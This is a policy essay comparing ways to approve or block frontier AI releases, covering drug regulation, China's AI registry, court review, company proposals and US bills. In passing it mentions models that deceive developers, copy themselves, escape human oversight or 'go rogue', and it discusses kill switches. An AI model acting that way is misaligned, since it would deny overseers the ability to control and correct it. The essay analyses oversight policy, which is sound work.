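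The 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe. It also ended the rule that a drug was approved automatically if the FDA missed its deadline. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of the harm the law had done. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

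Peltzman concluded that the law had kept useful drugs off the market, because the share of ineffective drugs among new products had not fallen. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account, reports his estimate that the law also doubled the cost of developing a drug and caused a net loss of $300 million to $400 million a year through illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

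Policymakers gave such estimates an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay published by the Cato Institute. Some of the resistance was political, but there were also good reasons for doubt. The 1950s had been an exceptionally productive time for drug research, and the easiest discoveries may have run out. In Britain, which did not yet demand proof that drugs worked, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending also fell during the 1960s, roughly threefold compared with sixfold in the United States. Regulation therefore probably explains a large part of the American decline, but not all of it.

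Peltzman's claim that the law had not reduced the share of useless drugs is harder to defend. The FDA had experts review more than 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone, and eventually judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. Keeping such products off the market saves patients money, and sometimes saves their lives by leading them to a treatment that works.

Hooper and Henderson go further than Peltzman. In an excerpt in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, they call the 1962 law a worse tragedy than thalidomide because it led to "six decades of lost lives". Nobody can count the people whom undeveloped drugs would have saved, so the comparison depends heavily on assumptions. Delay can clearly cause deaths, however. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic analysis, estimates that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits,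 so an ordinary timetable would have done great harm.

Regulators also have a reason to be too strict. The victims of a bad approval can be identified and can testify to Congress, while people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it exists. An AI regulator might feel less of this bias, because developers and their customers would complain loudly about a delay, but the patients whom a delayed model might have helped to cure would still go unnoticed.

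### How strict should approval be?

A reviewer can mistakenly approve a bad product or reject a good one. With a given amount of evidence, a stricter rule makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate the best balance between these mistakes for different diseases.

They first estimate the harm of giving patients a drug that does not work and the harm of denying them one that does, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes. They then calculate how likely each mistake is for a clinical trial of a given size and pass mark, and choose the size and pass mark that minimize the total expected harm.

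The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best chance to allow was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual level. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax.

A simplified example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose a new drug is equally likely to work or be useless. Under a strict rule, a trial passes 80% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of the useless ones, while under a lenient rule the same trial passes 98% and 25%.

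| | Deadly disease, no treatment | Milder disease, treatments exist |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rejecting a good drug | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of approving a useless drug | 10 | 100 |
| Expected cost under the strict rule | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Expected cost under the lenient rule | 2.3 | 12.6 |

A single standard for every release would therefore be wrong for AI too. A model that might help someone cause an epidemic resembles the cases in the right-hand column, since approving it by mistake would do far more harm than refusing it by mistake. A small update to a chatbot may belong in the left-hand column if delaying it would keep a useful fix from users. But nobody can yet fill in such a table for a frontier model, because evaluators don't know how often their tests would pass a dangerous model, whereas the error rates of drug trials are known.

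### China's approval system

China already requires approval for many AI products. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how the registry began as a light requirement and became a licensing system once regulators started withholding approval until a model satisfied them.

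Most of the assessment concerns what a model says. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, invasion of privacy and inaccurate answers. Companies must sample their training data for illegal content and test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

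By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process, so a permit system can handle many AI products. But checking answers against a list is much easier than finding out whether a model would deceive its developers. The 2024 standard urged companies to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks. The rules also exempt models that are not offered to the public, including those a company uses only internally.

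Loesel offers China as a warning that safety checks turn into political control. The example is imperfect because the 2023 rules required loyalty to socialist values from the start, though the procedure later became stricter. The Chinese system better supports the claim that a government which controls releases can make companies adopt its political criteria.

In a democracy, the abuse would probably be less visible. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $200 million, while making its model more favorable to the governing party would cost $1 million. An official might get that change just by hinting that the review was going slowly. The official would not have to refuse anything, so no court would ever see the case.

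### Limits on the power to refuse

Lawmakers can make such abuse harder by requiring the regulator to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, give written reasons and defend them in court, though each requirement has drawbacks. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 came with almost none of these protections.

When a regulator publishes its criteria, developers know what they must do, and it is easier to spot a refusal that has nothing to do with safety. The regulator could publish the risks it considers and the level of evidence it expects, but keep the exact test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them.

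A deadline stops officials from blocking a release indefinitely by doing nothing, but an overworked regulator will miss some deadlines. The law could treat a missed deadline as a refusal that the developer can immediately challenge in court. The regulator would then have to explain the delay to a judge, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court limited the power of a state board that had to approve films before the public could see them. The board had to decide quickly, and to stop a film it had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect the film. If judges treated an AI model as speech in the same way, the government would have to prove that a release was dangerous, and courts would settle most doubts in the developer's favour.

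Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this is avoidable. They argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, and that even if it did, courts would probably uphold an approval scheme with proper procedures. They see administrative law as a bigger obstacle, because Congress would have to pass a new statute to create the power and the ordinary rulemaking process may be too slow for AI. They also advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that both sides know when a refusal takes something away.

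The hardest of these questions is how closely judges should examine a refusal. If they reassess the science themselves, a developer with good lawyers can wear the regulator down, as manufacturers did over asbestos. If they accept whatever the regulator says about danger, an appeal offers little protection against a political decision. Courts could instead defer to the regulator on technical judgements but require strict proof that it applied its published criteria, and did so equally to rival developers. A regulator could still disguise a political refusal as a technical one, but it would have to put its reasons in writing and treat the next company's model the same way.

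## What powers do current proposals give reviewers?

At the end of 2026, Congress was discussing three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would let the federal government block a dangerous model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None has become law. OpenAI wants the government to test models but leave release decisions to developers. Anthropic accepts a government power to block releases, although a bill it circulated in the autumn would have made that power hard to use.

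### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, better-paid specialists and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for testing before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk the model poses given both.

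The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but would not have to follow CAISI's advice. If the deadline were missed, the developer could release the model. Updated versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed set thresholds.

The plan would bar federal agencies from using a frontier system that had never had a recognised safety evaluation, a sanction that does not depend on publicity. A developer that launched after CAISI missed its deadline might lose government customers until someone finished the evaluation. But as OpenAI words the rule, agencies could still use a model that CAISI had tested and strongly criticised, because an evaluation had taken place.

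OpenAI would not give reviewers a veto because it wants to protect "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. It also prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper" and warns against giving a young agency duties it cannot yet perform. In the same document, OpenAI argues that democratic governments should decide the rules for AI and the pace of its development. That is consistent with leaving release decisions to developers only as long as the rules are general. If a rule prohibits unacceptable risk, someone must decide whether a particular model breaks it, and under this plan the developer decides.

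Khan grants that it is legitimate to try to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and its users. She objects to the lack of a veto, the deadline, and the order of the steps. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI had working tests, California's SB 53 would lose its force before its replacement could function.

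Khan also doubts that CAISI would be independent enough. It would work with the developers to design its measures of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and would rely partly on figures they supplied. She argues that whoever defines those measures decides what counts as dangerous. The plan also depends on private assessors, who mostly do not exist yet. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks the government could assess them itself, perhaps sooner than private assessors could.

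More money would help reviewers meet the deadline. A House draft from June would have given CAISI $100 million a year, up from $15 million now, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Khan expects a greater shortage of people than of computing power, because running tests takes little computing power compared with training a model, and because AI companies pay far more than the government.

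### Has OpenAI changed its mind?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 did not make it more supportive of government gatekeeping. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. Three weeks later Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, complained of an "undefined federal process" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted federal testing to prevent harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards, but he did not propose that the testers be able to stop a release.

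By September OpenAI had gone further on what the rules should cover. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements and for governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. He wrote that developers should slow the growth of capabilities if they could not meet those bars otherwise. OpenAI also expected to support bills that materially raised the standard of safety, even if it would have designed them differently.

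This is a change of emphasis, since the June plan contained no such bar. But Lehane still presented that plan as the path to a federal law and named no official who could order a developer to stop. OpenAI's support for a specific bill that includes a veto would be much better evidence that its position has changed than its support for standards in general.

### What Anthropic proposed in June

Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least twice a year. An independent evaluator would review each report, with access to the unredacted text and the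 most capable models, and could publish any disagreement.

A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer or the evaluator had found that the models, with their safeguards, still posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

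The agency could seek a fine, a ban on releasing more covered models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Under the third violation, a complaint like METR's about having little time to test o3 could have had legal consequences.

The framework is less strict than Anthropic's comparison with aircraft certification suggests. It requires regular evaluations, but not one before each release, so a developer could launch a model that the agency might not evaluate until later. The ban would then apply to the next model. Anthropic also presented the whole blocking power as a set of options and suggested that lawmakers might begin with something lighter.

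One of those options would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. This would prevent an official from inventing a danger to punish a company. But the agency could also do nothing if the government learned from classified intelligence that attackers had found a use for a model that both the developer and the evaluator had missed, because none of the four violations would have occurred.

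The fourth violation also gives a developer a reason to play down its risks, because an honest report of a significant danger would be evidence against the developer. To counter this, Anthropic proposes penalising misleading statements and having the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in important cases. Another option would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

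### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It changed several of the June options to restrict the government more and developers less. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or government standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

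To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, because an evaluator's warning would not be enough. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of not stopping the model.

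That omission could matter a lot. Suppose holding back a model for six months would cost its developer and users $2 billion, while releasing it carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the cost of waiting. Commerce could present this estimate to the judge, but the bill would require the judge to weigh only the $2 billion.

The October draft also changed Anthropic's position on state law. In June, the company wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal regime was at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in its framework. The draft would have overridden SB 53 and similar laws in return for a weaker federal regime, and would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

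Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's best models with a letter that gave no details of the danger, and a court would at least have asked for some. That justifies a court hearing but does not explain the self-certified evaluators or the lopsided list of harms. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than its main rival on security, escaped models and automated research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would change, and that later proposals would take up some of the other complaints.

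### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan released a revised version in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and it adds recursive self-improvement to its list of catastrophic risks, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Independent organisations would verify developers' models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator and judges would have little law to guide them in deciding when a model is too dangerous.

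Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would at least give the practice a legal basis, which the June export controls arguably lacked.

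The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

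That emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months. Since developers replace their best models every few months, several generations could come out before routine tests began. Until then, the government could stop a model only if it had evidence of an emergency, and the evaluators best placed to find that evidence would not have started work.

Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills lists no review deadlines or appeal procedures, though Jacobs' office promises due process under SAFE. Deadlines and appeal procedures will affect the balance of power as much as the veto does. If a licensing law sets no deadline, an overworked regulator can hold a model back for months without refusing it, as happened with new chemicals after 2016. A developer can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, but it is harder to challenge an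 agency's failure to decide.

Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, created a power to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Reaching into training and internal use

The SAFE draft gives reviewers the most power over development. Under it, CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or what goes into building them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough to ban fully automated AI research.

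Limits on capabilities and limits on computing power would both be hard to design. A developer does not know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so it may discover only then that the model exceeds a capability limit. An official can check a limit on computing power in advance, but a company with better methods can build a more capable model within the same limit. If a company may only double its computing power each year, but its methods become three times as efficient, the effect is the same as a sixfold increase in computing power.

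OpenAI's blueprint also provides for reviews inside companies, but only to gather information. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine internal use of AI, security, monitoring and progress towards self-improvement, and report to CAISI. Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

Outside the three bills, support for emergency powers is growing. In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A kill switch helps if someone still controls the model when the danger becomes clear, which is least certain when a model has gone rogue.

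Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

A ban on recursive self-improvement needs a definition that developers can follow. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether such a ban would apply to a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or to one whose agent runs experiments and picks the best results. He considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers to rely on existing laws. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had met them.

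### The case for advice without refusal

When a reviewer has a veto, every false alarm blocks or delays a safe product. Suppose 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. A regulator that refuses every flagged model would stop 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. If the reviewer used the same test but could only advise, the developer would decide which flags were false alarms, and it might do this well because it knows its own system.

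If a model stays competitive for five months, a 45-day review uses up almost a third of that time. Some of the delayed models would help defenders repair software, as Mythos did. The delay is shorter if the review runs alongside the developer's own tests, but then the reviewer may see an unfinished version.

A veto also gives outsiders more reason to try to capture the regulator. Developers would have more to gain from shaping its benchmarks, hiring its staff and persuading it to delay their rivals, and politicians could use the veto to extract favours. An adviser has fewer favours to offer, and other evaluators can publish competing findings, whereas under a licensing system one office makes the final decision.

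These arguments are good for most risks but much weaker for catastrophes. In the example above, refusal is the better choice whenever a dangerous release would do more than about six times as much harm as losing a safe one. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the ratio could be in the thousands.

### The case for refusal

A developer that would bear little of the harm may reject safeguards that society badly needs. A reviewer with no stake in the launch does not have this conflict of interest, as long as lobbying does not compromise its independence.

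A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute made the argument about conflicts of interest to Senate leaders in September. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the coalition asks Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. It calls the companies' new promises of openness a step forward, but says the companies still decide how open to be.

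A regulator's power to refuse a release can also help a developer that wants to be careful. Delaying a launch puts the developer at less of a disadvantage if the regulator can refuse a rival's model on the same grounds. This only helps against rivals in the regulator's jurisdiction, since a developer abroad can still release.

The FAA and TÜV both failed to use a power they had, so a veto needs inspectors who can find out what the company knows. SAFE would put government staff inside the companies for this purpose. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on outside organisations, so the government would need to hire fewer experts, but there must be enough competent, independent assessors. Demand for them is already rising. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

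### The case for stopping development instead

Power over releases does not let reviewers prevent harm during training or internal use, or the theft of an unreleased model. The September letter cites models that escaped human oversight as a reason to examine models before both internal and external deployment.

An early stop may also be easier to enforce, because a developer has little money to recover before training begins. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a finished model will fight to use the model, much as established industries fought to keep asbestos.

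Halting development also has large drawbacks. It gives up useful models along with dangerous ones, at the point when regulators know least about what a model could do. Inspectors would need access to data centres and research programmes. A halt in one country could let developers elsewhere take the lead, so supporters need either international agreement or a good argument that the risk of continuing is worse. OpenAI itself writes that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, but that leaves open who decides when it is safe.

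### Designs in between

Lawmakers can give a reviewer powers beyond advising without letting it make the final decision on a release. Each of the following designs addresses one objection fairly well but leaves others open.

A time-limited hold lets the reviewer delay a release for, say, 30 days. That is long enough for a repair like the new classifier for Fable 5, which Anthropic trained in under three weeks, but too short for an official to suppress a model. The time limit therefore addresses the worries about speed and political abuse. But a developer that disagrees can wait and then release the model anyway, so a hold does little about a danger that nobody can fix in a month.

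Khan suggests an automatic extension when testing runs late, in place of OpenAI's automatic permission to release. Suppose CAISI has one team, each review takes 42 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If two developers submit models on the same day, the second review finishes on day 84. Under OpenAI's rule, the second model could come out on day 45, three days into its review. A single 45-day extension would allow enough time to finish. Three models submitted at once would take 126 days, which is longer than the deadline and extension combined, so an extension can handle a short backlog but not a permanent shortage of staff. Extensions also need a limit, because otherwise reviewers could delay a release indefinitely, and developers would in effect need a permit.

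A developer required to publish its reasons for rejecting advice still makes the final decision but has to defend it. OpenAI's plan includes a version of this requirement. It would work better if the developer had to answer each recommendation separately, some days before launch, so that customers, officials and its own staff had time to react. The requirement partly answers the objection about conflicts of interest. But it would not restrain a developer that is willing to be criticised, and some of the reasons may be too sensitive to publish.

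With an appeal to the board, a reviewer whose advice executives reject could take the matter to the company's directors, and the release would wait until they voted. Transluce is already due to send its findings to the OpenAI board committee that can halt releases, but it cannot make the company wait. An appeal would get a warning past executives with a launch date to meet, a barrier that kept Thiokol's objections from reaching NASA's senior officials. It would also give no government official a power to abuse. But directors answer to the company's owners, so the appeal is weakest where the public's interest differs most from the company's.

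Requiring a court order gives the decision to a judge, who neither sells the model nor runs the agency. This is the best protection against political abuse, but it can be slow, and judges are not experts on AI. The provisional orders Anthropic proposes would avoid some of the delay, because the agency could act at once and then have to persuade a judge before its order lapsed. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, about as long as such an order might, but Commerce never had to justify them to a court. Much depends on which side has to prove its case, as it did in the decision to launch Challenger.

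Congress could also postpone deciding how much power to attach to test results. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by congress.wiki, would use the results of a testing programme to recommend standards, certification and licensing rules. Lawmakers would then know more about how often the tests are wrong before making that decision. Waiting is sensible if dangerous models are still some years away, but not if companies are already running them internally.

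The table applies the three tests to the main federal proposals.

| Proposal | Who decides on release? | If the reviewer or regulator objects | If it is silent at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer | Release may go ahead; the developer publishes the findings and its response | Release may go ahead |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developer, within limits an agency can enforce | After a violation, fines, a ban on further models or limits on released ones, possibly through a court | Release may go ahead, but a missing evaluation is a violation and can block later models |
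| The bill Anthropic circulated | Developer, unless a court intervenes | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Release may go ahead |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developer, unless the regulator blocks the model | The regulator can stop the release | Release may go ahead if the regulator has not blocked it |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator | Release stops | Release waits, unless the law treats silence as approval |
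| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer, within government standards and subject to the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can stop the release | Release waits for testing, unless the law sets a time limit |
| Senate negotiators' September draft | Developer, under a duty of care | The government can stop the release | Depends on the final text |
| Sanders's bill | Congress, by banning superintelligence outright | The ban applies whatever a reviewer thinks | The ban still applies |
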